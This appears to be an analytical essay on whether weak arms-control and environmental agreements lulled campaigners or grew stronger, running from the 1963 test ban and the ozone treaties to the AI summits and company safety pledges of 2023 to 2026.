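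Protest collapsed much faster than testing. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives the same figures but dates the second to 1964.

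The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. It starts four years before the treaty, and the Berlin and Cuban crises came in between, so it can't show when the worry subsided. It also asked people to name the most urgent problem, so someone just as afraid of nuclear war in 1965 as in 1959 would have dropped out of the 64 per cent if another problem had come to seem more pressing.

Outside the United States, the movement against nuclear weapons was still growing after the treaty. About 200,000 people joined Easter marches in 13 countries in 1962, and half a million marched in 20 countries in 1964. If the treaty reassured people everywhere, it did not do so immediately.

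### Rival explanations for the decline

Part of the explanation is that the treaty worked. It moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, so much less fallout entered the air and milk. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but on a smaller scale. Bernard Feld, a physicist who supported arms control, later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". Parents who had joined the campaign because of strontium-90 had good reason to stop campaigning in 1963, and their reassurance was not false.

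But that parent had also been useful to people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Once the treaty had dealt with the most visible harm, the campaign lost many of the supporters who cared mainly about that harm, and too few remained to put much pressure on senators. The treaty pre-empted stronger action without deceiving anyone, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. Something similar could happen with AI. If governments dealt effectively with the harms that most voters encounter, such as fake images or chatbots that endanger children, the campaign for limits on the most capable models could lose those voters' support.

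Relations between the superpowers also improved. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war, and the next year was much calmer. Boyer accepts that fear of nuclear war depends on how likely the weapons are to be used as well as on how many there are, so some of the decline in fear was rational. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change of mood as early as January 1964 and attributed it to the end of the Cuban conflict, the treaty and signs of a wider rapprochement. The last two are hard to separate because the treaty was itself one of the main signs.

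The Vietnam War is a good explanation for the decline of antinuclear activism in the late 1960s but a poor one for its decline in 1964. The major American escalation came in February 1965, months after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. A few groups did turn to Vietnam earlier, including students at the University of Wisconsin, who stopped working on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about the war. After 1965 the war displaced nuclear weapons almost completely as a concern for activists. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine of an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent of people mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned nuclear war.

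Boyer adds several causes that had little to do with the treaty or the war. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and even of world peace. The theory of deterrence suggested that the arms race would reach a stable stalemate. Nuclear strategy became so technical that ordinary people felt unable to argue about it. The movement had also damaged itself. In 1960, after a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists, its board barred them from membership. Several directors resigned, the student branch broke away, and many young activists went on to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which thought SANE stuffy and elitist.

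SDS provides the most direct evidence that the treaty reassured anyone. Its 1963 manifesto, written soon after governments announced the treaty, cited the agreement as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. SDS concluded that the technocrats in Washington would manage the nuclear danger and that activists should concentrate on other abuses of power. Its members were politically sophisticated and distrusted the government, unlike the poorly informed public that Edelman thought symbols would quieten.

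Graham's polls also suggest that the people who follow a subject react most to events. In early 1950, after President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, support for seeking an arms agreement with the Soviet Union was 20 points higher than in a poll just before among the general public, and 29 points higher among college graduates. The two polls were worded slightly differently, so the figures are rough. If educated people, who run campaigns, react more to alarming news, they may also react more to comforting news.

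In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, published in Peace Magazine, the historian Lawrence Wittner lists the treaty and détente among the reasons protest declined, along with exhaustion and the Vietnam War. He writes that protest revived in the late 1970s, when contamination from nuclear power plants renewed people's fears, the end of the Vietnam War freed the peace groups, and the Cold War returned.

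The Partial Test Ban Treaty probably contributed to the sudden drop in American activism in 1963 and 1964, but it is much less likely to be the reason the drop lasted until the late 1970s. The treaty was still in force when activism recovered, so its existence wasn't enough to keep people quiet. Miller even saw the new movement as a reaction against the way governments had practised arms control, which campaigners thought had merely managed the arms race.

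### The long wait for a full test ban

As with the forest treaty, it matters whether a full ban was possible. In the summer of 1963, the choice was between a partial ban and no ban. Kennedy wanted a full ban, but the Joint Chiefs wouldn't support it, Miller writes, and Kennedy believed that the Senate wouldn't approve a treaty without their support. The superpowers had also failed to agree on inspections, with the United States insisting on seven a year and the Soviet Union offering three.

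In the preamble to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the parties said they sought to end all nuclear test explosions for all time and were determined to continue negotiating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated that aim in its preamble. It also required countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose powers later grew. Governments did not open the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature until 1996.

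A defender can describe this as controls tightening in three steps. However, the last step took 33 years and is still incomplete. During those years, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out roughly 1,200 underground tests. The 1996 treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and seven others of the 44, including China and India, have not ratified. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States began a moratorium in 1992, so both had stopped testing before a full ban was open for signing.

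The safeguards attached to the partial test ban are the best reason to think that it delayed a full ban. To get the treaty through the Senate, Kennedy's government promised the military an active underground testing programme, which sustained laboratories and careers that depended on testing. Opponents of a full ban therefore had more to lose each year, while the public had less reason to push them. But without a treaty, the same laboratories would also have wanted to continue testing, and would have done it in the open air.

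Some campaigners knew the risk and accepted it. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who want disarmament often accept limited measures if they can see them as part of a longer programme. People who want a stable military balance tend to be more suspicious of partial measures, which they see as missed opportunities to deal with the whole problem. The campaigners of 1963 hoped for a first step, but many had stopped campaigning by the time the next step was due.

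### How protest leads to talks

Protest can push governments into negotiating. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, combined a statistical analysis of American policy during the Cold War with case studies, and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of US decisions to seek talks on strategic arms. This is relevant to the lulling debate because the decline of protest after 1963 would not have mattered much if protest had no effect on policy.

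Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, distinguished two ways that protest affects the agenda. Sometimes it promotes a particular proposal, as when protest at home and abroad led the Eisenhower administration to give priority to a test ban, although the president had preferred other ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. At other times, protest amounts to a demand that the government "do something".

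The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s never got both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, as it had demanded. Its main effect was to bring arms control talks forward. President Reagan had wanted to finish a huge modernisation programme before entering new talks, but under pressure from the movement his administration agreed to meet the Soviet Union earlier and hurried to prepare its own proposals.

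Knopf found that protest had little influence on the details of a treaty once serious negotiations began. Its influence could return when the finished treaty needed the Senate's approval. Activists who stop protesting when talks open may therefore give up less influence than it seems during the negotiations, but more when the Senate considers the treaty. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979 after seven years of negotiation, reached the Senate during the long period of little protest. Miller notes that neither the Senate nor the public showed much enthusiasm for it, and the Senate never ratified it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December would have made ratification very hard even with large protests.

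The freeze movement also shrank after its main success. It drew about a million people to New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year. The movement lost momentum once talks were under way and Reagan had won re-election in 1984, and it merged with SANE in 1987. That December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed on-site inspections. The treaty was much stronger than the 1963 ban and came well after American protest had peaked, although Knopf's earlier research gave European protesters some of the credit.

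Critics of modest AI bodies can cite the nuclear freeze campaign as a case in which a government responded to a demand for limits with talks. But the 1987 treaty shows that leaders can still reach an agreement after protest fades if they want one for their own reasons. Campaigners who make a specific demand, as the test ban movement did, are also harder to satisfy with a meeting.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

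The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members, now almost every country, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. But it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected country may hold a veto. The convention is therefore legally binding but has hardly more means of checking compliance than a modest body has.

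The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it with a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The programme included Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes set up in the early 1970s that developed the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

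The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the hawks' best case. Miller wrote in 1984 that some agreements covered weapons that few countries had much incentive to use, and gave biological weapons as the example. The Soviet biological weapons programme was still expanding at the time. But the convention didn't lull the United States into giving up its own biological weapons, because President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969. It also didn't stop American officials from publicly asking about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in 1980, though they had no way to force an answer.

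The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not seem to have delayed inspection, because there was no real offer of inspection at the time. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and Western governments accepted a ban without them partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. If governments had refused to sign, there would have been no ban and still no inspectors.

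After the Cold War, government experts studied how inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention might work. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories. They had a nearly complete draft by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it that July, arguing that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose military and commercial secrets. The first objection is close to the concern about false reassurance, since an inspection system that misses cheats could make people feel safer than they are.

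An opportunity for stronger action came within three months. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Biological weapons rose to the top of the agenda, and governments already had a convention, experienced negotiators and a draft text. Defenders of existing institutions expect them to be useful in almost exactly this situation. But in December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement. The United States spent heavily on its own biological defences.

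The failure fits Keohane's warning about necessary members better than the reassurance effect. The United States rejected the protocol for reasons other than satisfaction with the convention, and there was no large public campaign for inspectors that the convention could have quietened. The institution made negotiating easier, as its defenders would predict, but that didn't help because the most important member didn't want the result.

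The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left chemical weapons without a modern ban but committed its members to keep negotiating about them, and in 1993 governments agreed on a chemical weapons treaty with compulsory inspections. Critics could point out that biological weapons, which already had a weak ban, did not get inspectors. However, biological weapons are harder to inspect. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, often with equipment that also makes vaccines, whereas a chemical arsenal usually requires larger plants and stockpiles. Training a frontier AI model currently takes a huge data centre, which makes it more like the chemical case, but copying a finished model is more like the biological one.

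Efforts to strengthen the biological convention have since moved slowly. Its members created a support unit with three staff in 2006. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which brought compliance and verification back into formal discussions after two decades, but in December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package that included new arrangements for scientific advice and international cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. The working group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due no later than 2027, and any member of the convention can block its proposals.

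## Weak treaties that were later strengthened

Governments have strengthened other weak agreements more successfully than the Biological Weapons Convention. Bodansky and Diringer (2010) argued in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* that few international regimes start out complete, and that they usually grow as members come to trust them and each other. They were writing about climate policy after Copenhagen and chose examples to show how regimes grow. Whether the weak start helped is harder to judge, because a strong agreement can follow a weak one without depending on it. A useful test is what negotiators would have lacked without the earlier agreement.

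### The ozone treaties

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to study the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation, and to share what they learned. They did not agree to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted controls but could not agree with the European Community on what kind. Thirty months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out those CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

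The Vienna Convention itself contributed little to the Montreal Protocol, though the sequence of the two treaties looks like strong evidence for modest bodies. The convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol, so its members had held no conference before the protocol was agreed. But a resolution from the Vienna meeting had asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to hold workshops and reopen talks, with the aim of a protocol by 1987. UNEP was itself a modest body, and it had been bringing governments and scientists together to discuss ozone since 1977. Without that preparation, the protocol might have taken a year or two longer.

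Other causes probably mattered more. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers proved that CFCs were responsible only after governments had signed the protocol. The hole had already alarmed the public by then, but it explains the cuts of 1990 and 1992 better than the protocol's original ones. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit by campaigners had forced its environmental regulator to set a date for deciding on further rules. American companies that expected limits at home had good reason to want the same limits for their foreign competitors.

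Accounts differ on when substitutes led chemical companies to support regulation. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, attributed American leadership partly to companies that had already developed acceptable alternatives to CFCs and therefore lobbied for a treaty. According to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, some companies lobbied against the protocol, developed profitable substitutes after governments adopted it, and by the early 1990s wanted stricter rules so that they could sell more of them. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling, which fits the later date better. In both accounts, the convention deserves little credit, because a promise to do research doesn't create a market for substitutes.

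The Montreal Protocol was much easier to strengthen than most treaties. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on a substance the protocol already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. The protocol also bans trade in controlled substances with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. *Using Trade Provisions* counts 19 amendments between 1990 and 2018 and 151 new members.

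China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered poorer countries no money or technology. Members responded in 1990 by creating a fund, and both countries joined soon afterwards (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, *Checking for Updates*, 2023).

Most of this growth came after governments had accepted binding cuts, so it is evidence about how a strong treaty becomes stronger. The two and a half years before Montreal provide narrower evidence against the critics, because campaigners, scientists and the American regulator still pressed for limits when the convention had none.

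AI may be harder to govern through a treaty that starts weak and is strengthened later. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) treated the Montreal Protocol in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* as an example of governance through continual revision, which they thought tends to appear where high politics is absent. Advanced AI may be central to the military balance between great powers, which CFCs never were.

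### What other weak agreements contributed

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which dealt with acid rain, also required no specific cuts at first. Governments disagreed about how serious the problem was, so they agreed to monitor it together. Bodansky and Diringer think the monitoring and research helped convince states that they needed to act. In 1985 many of them signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent, and further protocols covered other pollutants.

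A network of measuring stations takes years to build, so negotiators starting afresh in 1985 would have lacked important measurements. Those measurements helped change minds, but so did public alarm. West Germany, which had opposed strict controls, changed its position in 1982 amid fears about damage to its own forests.

Two voluntary codes on dangerous chemicals and pesticides, from the late 1980s, are closer to today's voluntary AI schemes. They set up a procedure for asking an importing country's government whether it would accept a shipment. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made the procedure compulsory. Its negotiators could copy rules that officials had already tried, and companies could not easily claim they were unworkable. But the convention still allows the trade if the importing country consents, and making a modest voluntary duty legally binding is much easier than introducing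 a ban.

The European Court of Human Rights built a record of fair judgments, which no negotiation could have supplied. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 allowed governments to join without accepting the Court's authority. It took eight years to set up the Court, two more for it to decide its first case, and another eight for it to find its first violation. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. By 2010 it was deciding more than 1,500 cases a year, and every member had accepted its authority. Bodansky and Diringer attribute the change mainly to trust. An AI body that found its first violation 18 years after its treaty was signed would be too late to affect any model now in use.

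### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It could inspect only with a government's agreement, though giving that agreement was often a condition of buying nuclear material or equipment. Its first inspection system, in 1961, covered only small reactors. When governments drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that decade, they required countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections, so they did not have to design a new inspectorate. A committee of the agency's members then agreed on standard terms between June 1970 and March 1971. Governments starting from scratch would have had no trained inspectors, existing contracts to copy or board to supervise the work.

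The new terms applied to many more countries, but they also restricted the inspectors. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and commercial secrets. Routine inspections therefore covered only the nuclear material a government declared, at agreed points within its plants. The agency could ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it did not use this right to look for hidden sites.

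Iraq took advantage of the gap. For years inspectors visited its declared sites and reported no missing material, and the head of the agency's inspection department called Iraq's cooperation exemplary. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same research complex the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered this work only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

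The IAEA's clean reports were accurate, but they covered only the material Iraq had declared, and it was easy to read them as covering all of its nuclear activity. Limited inspections could create false reassurance in this way. It is less clear how much the reports delayed a response. Israel did not believe that inspections were enough, and bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. An IAEA inspector resigned the same month and told the US Senate that the system could miss a weapons programme. Western intelligence agencies, which did not depend on the IAEA, also underestimated what Iraq was doing. The reports may have mattered most to governments whose companies were selling Iraq equipment, because they gave those governments a respectable reason not to ask questions.

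Less than a year after the discovery, the agency's board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. When the agency used that power in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare much more of their nuclear activity, admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take samples that can reveal hidden work. Each country decides whether to accept it. More than 140 have, but Brazil and Egypt still had not more than 25 years later.

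The response to Iraq also offers a rare comparison between an old body and a new one. In April 1991 the Security Council gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA, then 34 years old, and created a Special Commission to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA's first team reached Iraq in mid-May, and the Commission's first chemical weapons team arrived about four weeks later, in June. The Commission borrowed experts from governments, and Iraq had just lost a war, so the conditions were unusual. But with the Council's authority behind it, a new body could start almost as quickly as an established one.

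The IAEA's age helped it more during the slower work that led to the Additional Protocol. Its staff understood what they had missed, its board could decide by vote, and it already had inspection agreements with more than a hundred countries. A new organisation would have had to negotiate all those agreements before it could improve them.

### Starting small instead of starting weak

A few committed states can start with a demanding agreement and admit others as they become willing to accept its rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that this sequential approach leads to deeper cooperation than an agreement that includes nearly everyone from the start. Advocates of modest bodies often overlook this option and assume that governments must choose between a weak agreement and none.

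For example, suppose five governments are willing to cut a pollutant by 50, 40, 30, 10 and 0 per cent. If all five join and every decision needs consensus, they agree to no cut. If the first three go ahead alone, they can agree on 30 per cent. If cheaper technology later makes the fourth government willing to cut by 30 per cent too, it can join without weakening the rules. It can't then repeal the cut alone, because repeal would also need consensus. In the five-member agreement, the fifth government could still block any cut.

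The European Union grew in roughly this way, beginning in the 1950s with six countries and a fairly deep agreement on coal, steel and then trade. In his article on enforcement, Downs suggested that integration would have moved much more slowly if France and Germany had first sought a weak agreement that Britain would accept. Britain joined in 1973, on terms that others had written.

Downs also reported a comparison of 21 environmental agreements. Fourteen began with broad membership, soft commitments, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercive enforcement. Supporters of what Downs called the "transformational" approach recommend this design because they expect governments to want more cooperation after years of discussion and shared information. The other seven were sequential and had much stronger enforcement.

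| | Broad and soft | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 14 | 7 |
| Depth of the median agreement, on a rough scale | Baseline | 53% deeper |
| Later record | Nearly a third achieved nothing | Membership grew by 308% on average |

The difference in depth remained after Downs accounted for the size of the agreements. Downs, Danish and Barsoom returned to the question in their 2000 article "The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?"

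This is the most direct test of whether soft agreements deepen, but it is rough. It measured depth by how far members had changed their conduct since signing, whatever the reason, so an agreement scored well if new technology reduced pollution, even if the agreement itself had done nothing. Governments that choose a small, strict agreement may also be the most willing to act, or may face an easier problem. And a rise of 308 per cent may sound larger than it is, because a treaty that grows from five members to twenty can still leave out most of the world. Spilker and Koubi, who studied 162 countries' decisions on 220 environmental treaties, found that strict treaties do deter governments from ratifying.

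Defenders of modest bodies can also point out that more than two-thirds of the soft agreements were followed by at least some change. That could be a decent result where no government would have accepted a strict agreement. But the comparison weakens the argument that a modest body is the natural first step towards a strong one. If some governments are ready for binding rules, bringing everyone else in at the start may hold those governments back.

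Downs accepted that the sequential approach works only if the first members gain a lot from cooperating without the rest, which is a serious limitation for AI. His example of a failure was a ban on anti-missile research adopted only by developing countries, which would achieve very little because other countries do most of that research. A strict agreement on frontier AI among twenty countries without the United States or China would have much the same problem. The sequential approach might work better for rules on which AI products companies can sell, because twenty large markets could influence foreign developers as the CFC trade ban influenced outsiders.

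### The treaties that did not grow

Nearly every strong institution was weaker when it was new. If we look only at the strong ones, a weak start therefore seems promising, even if most weak bodies never develop. Laurens puts the number of international environmental agreements at around 3,600. If only one in a hundred had become much stronger, there would still be about 36 examples to cite.

Laurens and colleagues took a less selective approach, following 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, governments had not formally changed 230 of them, or 62 per cent. Some of the 230 were recent, and others may have developed through informal decisions or needed no changes. The convention on sea turtles in the Americas, for example, has had many supplementary resolutions but no amendment.

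Amendments usually strengthen a treaty. *Using Trade Provisions* rated a random sample of 183 amendments and judged that about 60 per cent clearly improved environmental governance, another 30 per cent probably did, and 2 per cent reduced protection. But many of these changes are small, such as adding a species to a list, so the share of treaties that became much stronger must be well below the 38 per cent that governments changed at all.

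Laurens and colleagues also found that governments changed deeper treaties somewhat more often, which counts somewhat against the idea that growth mainly adds to shallow ones. This result is fragile, because it disappeared when they analysed protocols and amendments separately.

Even this large sample contains only legally binding treaties. Most of the AI bodies are not treaties, and nobody has a comparable list of summits, advisory panels and voluntary schemes that shows how many grew, stagnated or closed. Governments may find it harder to strengthen a body that has no legal basis, in which case the treaty figures overstate the AI bodies' chances. But voluntary schemes may also be easier to change, because governments don't have to ratify the changes.

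### Features that went with growth

The table compares five cases on features that defenders of modest bodies often recommend. Governments strengthened the agreements in three cases, but in the other two they did not agree on inspectors for biological weapons or a treaty on forests.

| Subject | Dated reviews | Independent reporting | Simple amendment | Committed core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
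| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes, for substances already covered | United States, Canada, Nordic countries | Binding cuts, tightened repeatedly |
| Acid rain | Annual meetings | Yes | No | Nordic countries, later West Germany | Binding cuts after six years |
| Nuclear inspections | Every five years | Yes, mostly on declared material until the 1990s | Partly | United States and Soviet Union | Wider inspections |
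| Biological weapons | About every five years | No | No | Many Western states, but not the United States after 2001 | No inspectors |
| Forests | After five years | Some UN data | No | Canada and the EU | No treaty |

Scheduled reviews do little to explain why some weak agreements were later strengthened and others weren't. The Biological Weapons Convention and the UN Forum on Forests both had them, but governments disagreed at the meetings. A review gives supporters of stronger action a date to work towards, as the 1987 target did for ozone, but it can't make reluctant governments agree.

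The cases offer more support for independent reporting, but the larger study, by Laurens and colleagues, found no discernible benefit from provisions for public participation or for expert and stakeholder committees. They suggest that governments may ignore such committees or design them badly. Their measure combined scientific advice with public consultation and left out panels that sit outside a treaty, such as the UN's climate science panel, so it doesn't show how useful the UN's AI panel might be.

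Laurens and colleagues analysed protocols and amendments separately. They found that treaties with a regular conference of governments gained protocols at more than three times the rate of treaties without one, and amendments at more than four times the rate. This supports Keohane's view that standing arrangements make later agreements easier. The difference may also arise because governments create regular conferences when they already intend to do more. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for each treaty's subject and how far its members disagreed, but controls cannot fully measure intentions.

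Treaties with simple amendment procedures were also amended more often, but such procedures can fragment a treaty. Bélanger and Morin found in *Treaty Amendment Procedures* that most treaties offer states ways, often intricate, to avoid newly adopted obligations. The Montreal Protocol's binding majority votes are unusual, and governments accepted them for a narrow list of chemicals. They would probably be much more reluctant to let a two-thirds majority decide how they can train AI models.

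Every case had a committed core, so having one was not enough. The cases differed in whether that core included the countries a solution most needed. The United States, the largest producer and user of CFCs, was part of the core that wanted to limit them, and both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But the United States opposed both the inspection protocol for biological weapons and a forest treaty, and it stayed out of the binding Kyoto cuts.

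Five cases are far too few to establish any of this. A feature that has no effect but appears in three of the five cases at random would still match the three successes exactly one time in ten. Someone who tried four unrelated features of this kind would have about a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple claims. A weak start did not prevent binding limits on CFCs, and regular reviews did not produce inspectors for biological weapons.

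## AI summits and voluntary commitments since 2023

AI governance is too new for us to trace a weak agreement through decades of reviews and amendments. But governments have issued a declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023, and companies have made their own pledges. We can check whether they kept these promises and whether anyone used them as a reason not to legislate.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

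In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The signatories, which included the United States and China, said they would build risk-based policies at home, support a network of scientific research on AI safety and meet again in 2024.

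Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the summit and announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of AI science, and that South Korea and France would host further summits in 2024. Governments largely kept these promises. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Only the French summit was late, by about six weeks.

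Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. This work could have led to the first shared definition of an unacceptable AI risk. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* recorded that the proposals were due for discussion at the next summit, in France.

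The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, so the most demanding promise governments had made at any of the summits lapsed within nine months of being made. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement that praised the earlier summits and moved on to subjects such as access to AI and its energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

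The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has far more signatories and commits them to even less. Reported totals differ because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave 88 for 21 February and 91 three days later. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, for a total of 92. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration.

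| Summit | What governments declared about risk | Who signed | What they promised next | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm | 28 countries and the EU | A scientific report and another summit | Both delivered |
| Seoul, 2024 | Severe risks need shared thresholds | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Threshold proposals for the French summit | No shared thresholds |
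| Paris, 2025 | Brief mentions of safety | About 60 countries and the EU, but not the US or Britain | Follow-up at other meetings | Another summit, with a different agenda |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Only "potential security aspects" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Voluntary projects | Too early to judge |

The United States signed the summit declaration in New Delhi after declining to sign the one in Paris, a change that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called noteworthy. But the head of its delegation, White House science office director Michael Kratsios, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration cannot have committed the United States to much if it could sign in the same week as that statement.

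The summit texts became broader and shallower, and Malhotra and colleagues found that this combination lowered support for strict environmental rules the most. However, the industry programmes in their experiments at least cut pollution a little. The New Delhi declaration barely mentions the dangers of AI, so it seems unlikely to make readers think governments have done anything about them.

### Whether companies kept their promises

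In July 2023, before the first summit, the White House persuaded seven leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares safety information with governments. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

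The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had joined a year after the first group. Companies did best on helping people to trace AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them passed because they don't make models of that kind. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most about 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. Only the lower figure can be right.

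These scores reflect what companies disclose as well as what they do. A company may guard its weights carefully and have good reasons not to publish the details. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much a company would have done without the commitments. They noted that a public promise can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing, which is the critics' argument applied to companies.

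The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they called for each company to publish a document by a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that point. They were to publish their thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields.

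METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps the fullest count in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts these eight companies as having broken their promise. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has outside experts grade nine companies.

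The Seoul summit seems to have made some companies act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the first frameworks to September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one before the summit. The other nine came afterwards. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The deadline is the obvious explanation for the timing, though they might have published eventually without it. The eight companies that missed the deadline have not been given another, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the Seoul commitments.

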